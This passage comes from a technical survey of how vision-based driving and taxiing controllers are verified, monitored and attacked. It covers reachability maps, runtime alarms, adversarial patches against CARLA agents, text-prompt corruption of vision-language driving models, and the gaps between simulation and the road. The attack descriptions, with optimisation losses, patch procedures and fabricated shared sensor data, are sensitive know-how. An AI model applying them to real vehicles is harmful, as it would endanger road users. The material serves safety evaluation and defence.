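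The researchers then grouped the stress test's noise sequences by similarity and reconstructed one typical sequence for each group. Replaying these sequences reproduced the collisions in the same scenario and in similar ones. A sequence fixed before the drive was therefore enough to cause collisions, at least for noise that doesn't depend on the camera's view.

### Proving safety for a generated set of images

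A safety proof has to cover every image the controller might receive, but nobody can write down which pixel arrays are runway images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce runway images, using 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator's inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two numbers that represent other variation, such as where the centreline dashes appear in the view. Connecting its output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

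The aircraft moves according to

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi, \qquad \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step, $L$ the 5 metres between front and back wheels, and $\phi$ the steering angle in degrees. The hats mark the network's estimates. An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and parallel to it steers back at 3.7 degrees, if the network estimates its position correctly.

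Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre. They divided the state space into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verification tool bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every image that the generator can produce there. The equations of motion then give a box that contains every possible next state, and the program lists all cells that overlap this box.

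To check the first property, the program marks the cells beyond the runway's edge. It then marks any cell $c$ from which a marked cell can follow, and repeats until nothing changes:

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \in \mathrm{next}(c)} F(c'),$$

where $F$ is 1 for marked cells and 0 for the rest. Every unmarked cell is provably safe. A marked cell may also be safe, because the boxes include some states that the aircraft can't actually reach.

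The result covers almost any position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. For the second property, the program tracks all states the aircraft could reach after starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds this set shrinks to a small region near the centre and stays there.

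Julian and colleagues had made an aircraft that used this type of network leave the taxiway, though with a different steering rule. The proof is consistent with that result because it covers only images the generator can produce, which generally don't include adversarially perturbed ones. Katz and colleagues left the combination of ordinary variation and pixel noise to later work.

They measured how closely the generator matches the training images, using the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. For the worst-fitting image, the nearest generated image had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. But even a small distance could matter. Changing all 128 pixel values by 0.028, which was enough to cause a failure in the stress test, produces a distance of only 0.32, less than changing one pixel from black to white would. The distance measure can therefore help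 a tester choose between generators, but it can't show that the proof holds for real images.

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to lane following in CARLA and on a small physical car. Their calculation also covers every image within a fixed pixel distance of a generated one. They assume that every real view lies within that distance of some generated image. If the distance is large enough to cover both the generator's error and a tester's perturbation, the guarantee also holds against perturbations chosen at each step.

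To save computation, Ma and colleagues verify only a random sample of $N$ starting states, each for a limited number of steps. If $M$ of them pass, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

$$\frac{M}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

If all of 1,000 sampled starting states pass, the formula gives 95 percent confidence that at least 95.7 percent of all starting states would pass. A standard binomial calculation would raise that bound to 99.7 percent. The guarantee is statistical over starting states but worst-case over images. Ma and colleagues also used the verification bounds during training, which made the controller easier to verify.

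### Mapping the states that lead to failure

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal used the simulator's own images, so they didn't need a generator. They calculated the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within a given time.

Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure state, negative if $x$ is itself a failure. For the aircraft, $l(x) = 10 - |p|$. Let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest value that $l$ takes between time $t$ and the end of the run. The tube then consists of the states with $V \le 0$ at the start. In small time steps, the calculation works backwards from the end:

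$$V(x,t) = \min\big\{\, l(x),\; V(x', t+\Delta t) \,\big\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under the controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves the continuous-time version of this equation. The program only needs to know what the controller does at each point of a grid, which takes one rendered image and one run of the network per point. Chakraborty and Bansal added the distance along the runway as a third variable and used 101 values of each, or about a million images.

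The reachability calculation took 6.5 hours. Simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every step. Reachability is therefore faster if the tester wants a complete map, but random search can be quicker for finding a single failure. The paper's example of a hard failure took an average of 145 random runs to find, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run.

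In that example, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. The aircraft taxied correctly from the same state when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. At a point 80 metres further along, the aircraft failed at night because the centreline was too dark. They also computed the tube for a perfect network that always estimates the state correctly, which separates failures caused by vision from those in which the aircraft starts too close to the edge to turn back.

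Unlike the proof by Katz and colleagues, this map gives no strict guarantee. The grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it, and a failure confined between them could go unnoticed. The map also applies only to the time of day and weather in the rendered images, and it includes no deliberate perturbation.

### Using the map to monitor and retrain the controller

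*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) replaced the grid with a neural network that learns $V$ from about a million sampled states. It covered three times of day and two cloud conditions on each of five runways.

They then labelled images as safe or unsafe according to the tube and trained a classifier to recognise the unsafe ones during operation. The classifier raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which they set using unsafe images kept out of training. If new images come from the same distribution, the method guarantees that at least 99.5 percent of the unsafe ones cause an alarm. In tests on images from the evening, a time of day missing from the training data, the average was 99.2 percent. The stricter threshold also caused more false alarms and reduced average accuracy from 94.3 to 89.8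 percent. On one runway absent from the training data, accuracy fell to about 71 percent.

The labels come from a learned approximation of the tube, so the guarantee concerns agreement with that approximation rather than with what the aircraft would do. They are still better than labels based on the size of the network's estimation error. When Chakraborty and colleagues labelled images by error size, some states with large errors were safe and some with small errors led off the runway. This agrees with the weak link between component errors and driving failures in the steering and stop-sign studies.

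In one test, reducing the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second at each alarm cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because the tubes cover ten seconds and a slower aircraft needs longer to reach the edge. Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the controller on images from the unsafe states, which made the tube 20 percent smaller. But on another runway, the retrained controller failed from some states that the original had handled.

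### Allowing for the worst error at every moment

None of these maps includes an adversary. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adds one that corrupts the controller's estimate of the state. The controller receives $x + e$ instead of $x$. The adversary can choose a new error $e$ at every moment, within fixed bounds. A starting state is safe only if no sequence of errors within those bounds can make the aircraft fail. This is the strongest form of the per-step design, because the adversary knows the true state and plans ahead perfectly.

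Lin and colleagues took the bounds from the network's errors on simulator images. With bounds that contain 99.68 percent of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway. About one image in 300 causes an error outside these bounds. With bounds that contain 99.7 percent, the proof fails for this controller, but other settings of the two steering gains remain safe. The errors come from unaltered images, so the proof covers an image perturbation only if the estimates stay within the bounds. A tool like Marabou could in principle calculate how far a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the estimates for a given image, which would connect the two kinds of analysis.

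Lin and colleagues also show that a random search can miss failures even when it looks complete. They simulated 10,000 rover drives with random errors from each state on a grid. The estimated unsafe set stopped changing after about a tenth of the drives, but it left out many states from which the worst-case errors cause a collision.

| Study | What varies | Kind of result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
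| Julian and colleagues | Perturbed images | Examples of failures | 1–6 hours (tree search) or 24–36 hours (deep Q-learning) |
| Katz and colleagues | Ordinary images from a generator | Proof, relative to the generator and the equations of motion | Two bounds for each of 16,384 cells |
| Ma and colleagues | Generated images and small pixel differences | Proof for sampled starts, statistical bound for the rest | One analysis per sampled start |
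| Chakraborty and Bansal | Ordinary simulator images | Approximate map of unsafe states | 6.5 hours |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Ordinary simulator images in six conditions | Approximate map, learned by a network | 15 hours |
| Lin and colleagues | Any estimation error within bounds | Proof, relative to the bounds and the equations of motion | Up to 2 seconds per map |

### Why traffic is harder

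The computation a grid requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed an indoor robot with five variables. Even with a coarser grid, the analysis used 24 million points and took 6.5 days. A car and one other vehicle have at least eight variables, if each has two coordinates, a heading and a speed. With 101 values of each variable, the grid has about $10^{16}$ points and would take nearly eight million years at the speed of the taxiing calculation. With ten values of each, it would take about a month, but neighbouring points would be many metres apart.

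Learned approximations of the reachable set don't need a grid. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) trains a network to predict the set of states that a road vehicle can reach, and the network is fast enough to use while driving. Its input is the vehicle's state rather than a camera image, so the analysis doesn't cover perception errors. The predicted set also has errors, and without a bound on them it can't be used to prove that a state is safe.

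The memory of an object tracker adds variables. A generator for traffic scenes would have to cover every arrangement of vehicles, which is much harder than placing a few painted lines in a 128-pixel image. The analysis also needs assumptions about other drivers. If they may do anything, almost every state close to another car is unsafe, since that car could swerve at any moment. If the analysis instead assumes a model of their behavior, the proof holds only for drivers who follow it.

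## Complete driving agents under attack in simulation

Formal analysis can't yet cover a camera-driven car in traffic, so researchers attack driving agents in a simulator and record how they drive. An agent is the complete driving software, including any hand-written rules. Most of these studies choose the perturbation without using the vehicle's state. They can show that an attack works on a whole agent, but they provide little evidence about whether feedback from that state makes the attack more harmful.

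### Rules that cancel a misled prediction

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three published, unmodified agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which agents drive set routes in CARLA. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which a controller converts into steering and speed, while Rails outputs steering, throttle and braking directly. The attacker knows the image network's parameters but has no access to the controller, the rules or the other sensors.

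They prepared each patch on recordings and then tested it in a drive. They drove each agent along a straight road five times or through a right turn eight times and recorded its camera images. A program drew a candidate patch into every image at the right size and angle, with small random changes of colour and some blur to match the simulated camera. Over 500 rounds, gradient steps adjusted the patch to minimise a loss. To stop an agent that predicts waypoints, the main part of this loss is

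$$A = \sum_i \big(x_i^2 + y_i^2\big),$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of waypoint $i$ relative to the car. The loss is zero when every waypoint is where the car already is. For a steering attack, the loss measures how far the predicted direction and speed are from the ones the tester wants. The finished patch stayed the same throughout the simulated drive.

| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch, rules off | Constant false direction, rules off |
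|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stops | Prediction changes, car stays in lane | Car leaves its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| NEAT | Car stops | Prediction changes, car stays in lane | Car stays in lane | Car leaves its lane |
| Rails | Car stops | No result reported | – | – |

For the stopping attack on TCP, Wong and colleagues also tested a patch of random noise and a patch optimised without the adjustments for colour and resolution. The car drove past both and stopped only at the fully optimised patch, and three repeats gave the same result. The simulator's daylight bleached the patch's colours, so the researchers switched off the lighting on the patch, which made the attack easier.

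The steering patches changed the network's prediction but not the steering command, because TCP and NEAT both have a rule based on GPS. If the predicted waypoints point too far from the next GPS target on the route, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target. Even when the researchers replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. With TCP's rules switched off, the steering patches caused a lane infraction.

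Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town, so an attack may be possible in the others. The rule replaces only the direction, which may explain why it didn't prevent the stopping attacks.

The NEAT patch failed even without the rules. Wong and colleagues think this is probably due to NEAT's PID controller, which bases each command on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. But the same controller let a constant false direction through, so the patch's effect may have been too weak or too brief.

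Rails doesn't use GPS targets, and its network's output goes directly to the controls. A steering attack would probably have the best chance against it, but the study doesn't report one. The road markings described earlier succeeded against a network that also output steering directly. Wong and colleagues point out that this network was made for an older version of CARLA, and that newer agents add controllers and rules.

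### What a driving score measures

The CARLA Leaderboard combines progress and traffic offences in a driving score:

$$\mathrm{DS} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

$R$ is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The factor $p_j$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, and hitting a second reduces the score to 36.

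Sahu and colleagues used this score to test two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine cameras with LiDAR. The agents drove a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic, simulated at 20 steps per second. One attack blurred the camera images, imitating the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those that electromagnetic interference can cause. A third made small pixel changes that lead object detectors to report objects that aren't there. These changes were computed without access to the tested agents.

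These attacks are the borderline case of the per-step design mentioned earlier, because none of them uses the vehicle's state or the agent's behaviour. The table gives the driving scores when the attack changed every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2.

| Attack | Transfuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
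|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| False objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| False objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

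Blurring every image reduced both scores to nearly zero, and blurring fewer images did less harm. The other attacks did not follow this pattern. With the false-object attack at limit 4, Transfuser scored much lower when the attack changed every fourth image than when it changed all of them. Doubling the limit to 8 while still changing every fourth image raised the score from 1.1 to 21.6.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the perturbation covers something important at a critical moment. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the study reports only one drive for each setting. They note that a slightly different command at one step can change how the surrounding traffic behaves, and that the simulator is partly random. They therefore rely on totals for the whole drive, but these can also vary a lot between drives, because a single collision deducts 40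 points.

Interfuser's results show the problem most clearly. Its unattacked drive ran out of time after 74 percent of the route because the agent drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. Yet 16 of its 18 attacked drives finished the route, three of them with a perfect score. The attacks may have made the agent less cautious, but a second unattacked drive might also have finished.

Similar scores can also come from very different driving. Under constant blur, Transfuser scored 0.13 after covering 65 percent of the route with 11 collisions and three red-light violations. Under constant strong stripes, it scored 0.26 because it got stuck after about 3 metres with no recorded infraction.

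### A detector that has yet to drive

Sahu and colleagues also propose a detector that checks whether images from three cameras with overlapping views are consistent with each other and with the previous images. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares the three views, and another compares the current and previous images. The detector labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

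The researchers trained the detector on one route and tested it on another, where it labelled all 4,450 samples correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters, labelled 98.1 percent correctly. But the new detector was trained on all three attacks. Methods trained only on normal images detected the blur but couldn't reliably distinguish the other two attacks from normal images.

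None of the 1,780 normal samples caused a false alarm. If the samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system processing 20 images per second would raise a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

No simulated car acted on the detector's alarms, so its accuracy is a component-level result. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop, but leave this to future work. A stopped car is safer than one that drives on with blurred images, but Wong and colleagues count a stopped car as a successful stopping attack.

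### Deviation beyond the unperturbed drive

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) compares attacked and normal driving at every step instead of only at the end of the route. It tests two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which receive camera images and a text prompt. The models output a planned path and a short written explanation, such as that the car should slow down to keep its distance. The attack corrupts only the text prompt, by changing capital letters, scrambling words or altering characters, much as a faulty speech-recognition system might.

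On recorded images, the researchers tried up to 100 corruptions on each of 195 samples and counted a success if any of them worked. In closed-loop simulations of 50 short drives, they applied one new random corruption at each step, regardless of the vehicle's state or the effect of earlier corruptions. The closed-loop test is therefore closer to a random-noise control than to an attack that adapts to the car's behavior.

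The researchers measure success by how far the car is from where the recorded vehicle was at the same moment. Even an unperturbed car drifts away from that recording, so a simple distance limit would count ordinary driving errors as successful attacks. The excess deviation subtracts them:

$$\Delta_t = \lVert p'_t - p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t \rVert - \lVert p^0_t - p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t \rVert$$

Here $p'_t$ is the car's position at step $t$ with corrupted text, $p^0_t$ is its position in the unperturbed drive, and $p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t$ is the recorded position. If the unperturbed car is 2.0 metres from the recorded position and the perturbed car is 2.3 metres from it, the excess is 0.3 metres.

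An attack succeeds if the excess, averaged over some window of consecutive steps, is above a limit. The window is used because an average over the whole drive could hide a departure near the end, and a single step could reflect a momentary glitch. The main results use a limit of 0.5 metres and a window of at least four steps. The length of the window has little effect on the success rate. Requiring 11 steps instead of four lowers it from 72 to 68 percent for Alpamayo 1 and from 48 to 40 percent for Alpamayo 1.5.

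| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded images, up to 100 attempts, average path error up by more than 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Simulated drive, excess above 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| Simulated drive, excess above 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| Simulated drive, excess above 3 m | 32% | 20% |

Even with the same 1-metre limit, random corruptions succeeded more often in the closed-loop test than the best of 100 did on recorded images, possibly because small errors accumulate as the car drives. However, the tests used different scenes, and the closed-loop test requires only a brief large deviation, whereas the recorded-image test averages the error over the planned path.

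The measure has weaknesses too. If the unperturbed car is a metre to the left of the recorded position and the perturbed car is a metre to the right, the excess is zero although the cars are two metres apart. The measure also counts a car as deviating if it follows the correct path slightly late. At 36 kilometres per hour, a delay of only 0.05 seconds puts the car half a metre behind.

A single unperturbed drive also can't show how much two normal drives differ. One window anywhere in the drive is enough for an attack to count as a success, so ordinary variation could produce some of the reported successes. Scoring a second unperturbed drive of each clip as if it were an attack would show how many, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't report doing this.

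The written explanations did not reliably indicate how the car drove. On recorded images, at least one of the corruptions changed the explanation's overall meaning in 83.6 percent of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 42.2 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. These changes correlated only weakly with changes in the path. The closed-loop success rates for explanations are inconsistent. For Alpamayo 1, the main text gives 48 to 62 percent, while an appendix gives 78 to 90 percent with the default window. The path figures are the same in both places.

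Correctly spelled prompts with malicious instructions had little effect on the explanation or the path. The way the text was written evidently affected the models more than its instructions did. A simple filter that corrected spelling and formatting reduced the attack's success rate for explanations on recorded images from 83.6 to 42.8 percent.

### When a perturbation removes a failure

In the drives that counted as successful attacks, Alpamayo 1 collided three or four more times when the text was corrupted than when it was not. Looking only at these drives makes finding harm more likely, because an attack counted as successful only if the car ended up further from its recorded position than it did without the corruption.

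Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with uncorrupted text, and some corruptions made this less frequent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues argue that this isn't an improvement, because a car that already drives badly is sensitive to small changes, and a perturbation can hide one failure while causing another. That is reasonable, but the same sensitivity could also explain some of the failures that the corruptions appear to cause.

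A fair comparison counts the drives that fail only with the perturbation and those that fail only without it. Suppose four drives fail only with it and none fail only without it. If the perturbation had no effect, a split this one-sided, in either direction, would occur one time in eight. A few extra collisions in 50 clips are therefore weak evidence, even if the perturbation never prevented one.

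### Simulation without a second image

Bouzidi and colleagues describe their evaluation on NAVSIM as closed-loop, but it is only partly so, because the planner works from recorded images and never receives new ones. A simulated controller and a simple vehicle model follow the planned path, and the benchmark checks the resulting motion against recorded traffic and the road layout. The full title of the NAVSIM paper includes the word "non-reactive", so the other vehicles presumably keep to their recorded movements whatever the tested car does.

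This test attacks recorded images and adds vehicle dynamics only afterward. It is more informative than measuring steering error because it shows whether the attacked plan leads to a collision. But the car follows a single plan to its end, so the test can't show whether replanning from new images would correct the error or add to it.

The study compares attack objectives in a well-controlled way. Its new attack rewards dangerous paths, while an existing attack called DP-Attacker maximises the planner's training loss under the same limit on pixel changes. On the planner GTRS-Dense, the collision rate was 7.9 percent without an attack, 7.5 percent under DP-Attacker and 25.8 percent under the new attack. A third attack, which changed the network's internal features as much as possible, lowered the rate to 5.7 percent. Severely disrupting the network can therefore leave the collision rate almost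 unchanged or even reduce it slightly.

### How the loop weakens or strengthens an attack

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, study cars that share sensor data by radio to detect objects hidden from one of them. The attacker controls one of these cars and alters the data it shares, so that another car perceives a nearby vehicle up to half a metre from its true position. Over many frames, these shifts can make the vehicle appear to move into the lane or conceal a real move into it.

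The attacker observes traffic with its own sensors, predicts how it will develop, and updates its plan at each step of the drive. It alters shared data instead of a camera image. On single frames, the attack produced the intended false position in 75 to 94 percent of cases. In closed-loop CARLA simulations, making a vehicle appear to move in caused unnecessary braking in 75 percent of scenarios, while hiding a vehicle's real approach increased the risk of collision in only 40 percent.

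These percentages show that an attack can control what a car perceives without making it drive dangerously. They measure different outcomes, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure the loop's effect. To find out how much the attacker's replanning contributes, a tester would have to compare the attack with one planned entirely before the drive.

In a drone-landing test, *CHAI* (2025), an attack that uses misleading text on signs, succeeded more often in closed-loop simulation (92 percent of cases) than on images (68.1 percent). One possible reason is that a moving drone captures the sign repeatedly from different positions, which gives the attack several chances to succeed.

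The loop can therefore strengthen an attack that needs to succeed on only one of many images. It weakened the attacks on TCP and NEAT because their GPS rules cancelled false steering predictions. It also weakened the attacks in the stop-sign tests, where the car stopped even though it failed to detect the sign many times.

### Controls for a benchmark

The table compares the controls in the four studies that report them in most detail.

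| Study | Test design | Drives without an attack | Random control | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Designed on recordings, tested in a drive | Yes | Noise patch, for stopping TCP | Three, for stopping TCP |
| Sahu and colleagues | Chosen per step from the image | One per agent | None reported | None reported |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Random text corruption at each step | One per clip | The attack is itself random | None reported |
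| Bouzidi and colleagues | Recorded images, one plan per scene | No drives; unattacked plans | Random patch | Fixed random seed |

Repeated drives without an attack show how often the agent fails anyway. The agent that Piazzesi and colleagues tested collided in 16 percent of its normal runs. If an attack raised that rate to 50 percent, a tester would need about 26 drives with the attack and 26 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an increase to 30 percent would take about 140 drives of each kind.

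Testing a random perturbation of the same size and in the same place shows whether an attack's effect depends on its optimised pattern. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a patch on the vehicle ahead with an optimised pattern and with a random one. They report the collision rate and a separate "attack success rate".

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch | "Success", random patch | "Success", optimised patch |
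|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 45% | 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55% | 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 48% | 51% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 42% | 52% |

The random patch hardly changed the collision rate, yet its "success rate" was between 42 and 55 percent. For GTRS-Aug, its success rate was almost as high as that of the optimised patch, which more than tripled collisions. Without the random patch for comparison, a reader could easily take a success rate of 51 percent as evidence of a powerful attack.

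A benchmark also needs several random seeds. Different simulator seeds change the traffic and show whether an attack works in more than one situation. If the tester optimises a patch or trains a generator, repeating that process with new seeds shows whether the result depended on a lucky search. Running the attacked and unattacked drives with the same traffic seed makes the comparison more precise, but the drives can still diverge once the tested car behaves differently and other vehicles react to it.

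The main results should be system-level measures, with collisions, lane departures and route completion reported both separately and in a combined score. Recording the network's output and the final command at each step also helps explain why an attack fails, as it did in the tests on TCP.

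## What a simulated result says about a vehicle on the road

Even with repeated drives and random controls, a benchmark measures only what a car does in a simulator. The simulator replaces the real camera view with rendered images and the real dynamics with a vehicle model. It also determines how long the software takes to respond, how other road users behave and what the attacker knows. Any of these can be wrong, which can make the car look safer or less safe than it would be on the road.

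| Part of the simulation | How it can cause a false failure | How it can hide a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | The software misreads rendered images but would read real ones correctly | The renderer leaves out glare, dirt or lens damage |
| Vehicle model | The simulated car responds faster to a bad steering command | The simulated car brakes harder than a real one can on a wet road |
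| Timing | The simulator waits for an attack that is too slow for a moving car | The simulator also waits for the driving software, so the car reacts sooner |
| Other road users | Other cars keep to a fixed path and drive into the tested car | No car follows closely when the tested car brakes for no reason |
| Attacker's access | The attack uses information that no real attacker would have | The test omits a kind of change that a real attacker could make |

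### How small a gap can change the result

In the invented lane-keeping example, a steady bias takes the car out of its lane only if it exceeds 0.85 metres. If a perturbation causes a bias of 1.0 metre on rendered images but only 0.8 metres on real camera images, the simulated car leaves its lane and the real one doesn't. A 20 percent difference in the perturbation's effect can therefore produce a false failure, or hide a real one if the simulator underestimates the effect.

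The vehicle model matters most when an attack is short. The simulated car in the example removes a fifth of the perceived offset at each step, so ten steps of the full bias move it 0.89 metres, which takes it out of its lane. If the real car's steering responds more slowly and removes only a tenth, the car moves 0.65 metres in ten steps and stays in its lane, although a longer attack would push it out too. The simulation can also be too optimistic if the simulated car brakes harder than the real one. In the stop-sign tests, the car always stopped at one altered sign when it braked hard, but sometimes ran it when it braked more gently.

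A synchronous simulator pauses while the driving software and the attacker compute, so it leaves out both of their delays. If the real software needs 0.2 seconds to respond to an image, a car at 30 miles per hour travels another 2.7 metres before it starts to brake. A tester can measure the software's delay on the car's own computer and add it to the simulation.

Differences between simulated and real images are harder to correct. One of the steering networks that Ul Haq and his co-authors tested often made larger errors on simulated images than on matching real ones. Engineers also report that simulators can struggle to reproduce complex road layouts, traffic behaviour, weather and materials, and that their sensor models need improvement, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

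A renderer that models only clean lenses can also miss whole classes of failure. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing the images from two lenses. The researchers recorded the same scene with clean covers on both lenses and then with a scratched cover on one. With the scratched cover, part of the scene appeared as a solid surface much closer to the camera. This is a component-level result, and no car acted on it. However, a simulator that doesn't model lens damage could not have produced it.

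Whether a simulated attack is a threat on the road depends on the attacker's access as well as the simulator's accuracy. A perturbation added between the camera and the software requires access to the car's internal data. If no real attacker could get that access, the software still fails on that input, but the attack isn't a threat on the road. A physical change to the scene needs no access to the car, but it has to work through a real lens, in changing light and from a range of distances.

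### Failures that depend on the renderer

An adversarial search is more likely than an ordinary test to find failures that exist only in the simulator, because it selects for whatever causes damage there. Let $D(g)$ be the damage that an attack $g$ would do to the real car, and let $\xi(g)$ be the simulator's error. The search maximises

$$D_{\text{sim}}(g) = D(g) + \xi(g),$$

so it favours attacks for which $\xi$ is large and positive. Suppose 100 attacks would all do the same real damage, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the attack that looks worst overstates the real damage by 2.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 attacks it overstates it by 3.2. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres of lane offset, that is 32 centimetres. Real attacks differ in the damage they do, and similar attacks share similar errors, so the effect will usually be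 smaller. But it grows with the number of alternatives, and a per-step generator chooses again at every step.

A per-step attack can also exploit the renderer's peculiarities, because it computes each perturbation for one exact rendered image. Unless the tester adds sensor noise, lens blur or compression, the image has none, and the same simulator state always produces the same pixels. The image may also contain details that a real camera would not record, such as jagged edges or a road texture that repeats every few metres. If the driving software is unusually sensitive to such a detail, the gradient will point the attack towards it. A generator trained over thousands of simulated drives can learn to time its perturbations for the places where the detail appears.

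An attack may work in a simulator only because of errors in the rendered images. Repeating the drive in the same simulator doesn't reveal this, even with new random seeds, because the same rendering errors recur each time. A tester can add realistic noise and blur after the attack computes its perturbation and check whether the attack still works. This test only covers differences the tester has thought of, so a different simulator or a physical camera is a better check.

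### Replaying a failure elsewhere

A replay in a second simulator tests different things depending on what the tester transfers. The strictest option is to transfer the recorded pixel changes. The second simulator draws a slightly different image from the same vehicle state, so the changes may no longer fit. If they don't work, that doesn't show that the original weakness was an artefact of the first simulator.

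Running the generator itself in the second simulator, with its settings unchanged, is a fairer test of a per-step attack because the generator can compute perturbations for the new images. The tester shouldn't retrain it there, because it could then learn to exploit the second renderer's errors, and two unrelated artefacts would look like confirmation. The tester also has to repeat the unperturbed drive and the random-noise control, since the car may drive badly in the second simulator even without the attack.

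A tester can reproduce just the error from the simulation on a physical car at a closed test site, for example by adding a false distance to the software's estimate. This checks the vehicle model, the delays and the controller. Showing that a camera image could cause the error requires a separate test with a real camera.

Replaying a failure in a second simulator gives evidence of whether it is a real weakness, but not proof. As an invented example, suppose that half of the failures found in one simulator are real weaknesses, and that 80 percent of real weaknesses and 20 percent of artefacts recur in the second. Then 80 percent of the failures that recur are real, as are 20 percent of those that don't. If both simulators use the same game engine or road textures, artefacts recur more often and the replay is weaker evidence.

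Replaying only the failures also can't reveal what the simulator hides. If $p$ is the share of scenarios that fail in simulation, the share that would fail on the road is

$$P(\text{road failure}) = p\,P(\text{road failure} \mid \text{simulated failure}) + (1-p)\,P(\text{road failure} \mid \text{simulated pass}).$$

For example, suppose 20 percent of scenarios fail in simulation and 70 percent of those also fail on a test track, while 5 percent of the simulated passes fail there. The failure rate on the track is 14 plus 4, or 18 percent. This is close to the simulated 20 percent, but more than a fifth of the track failures come from scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation. Testers can find these failures only by also running some of the simulated passes on the track. The Volkswagen tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues support doing this, because disturbances that looked mild on recorded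 data sometimes caused failures on the street.

### Realistic images and adversarial traffic

Replacing the game-engine renderer with a generator network trained on real photographs can narrow the image gap. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this for two published end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, which learned to drive from real images. A simple simulator called MetaDrive moves the vehicles. The generator then draws realistic camera images from the positions of the lane markings and vehicles, and the tested model uses these images to plan a path. The simulated car follows this path, which determines the next images.

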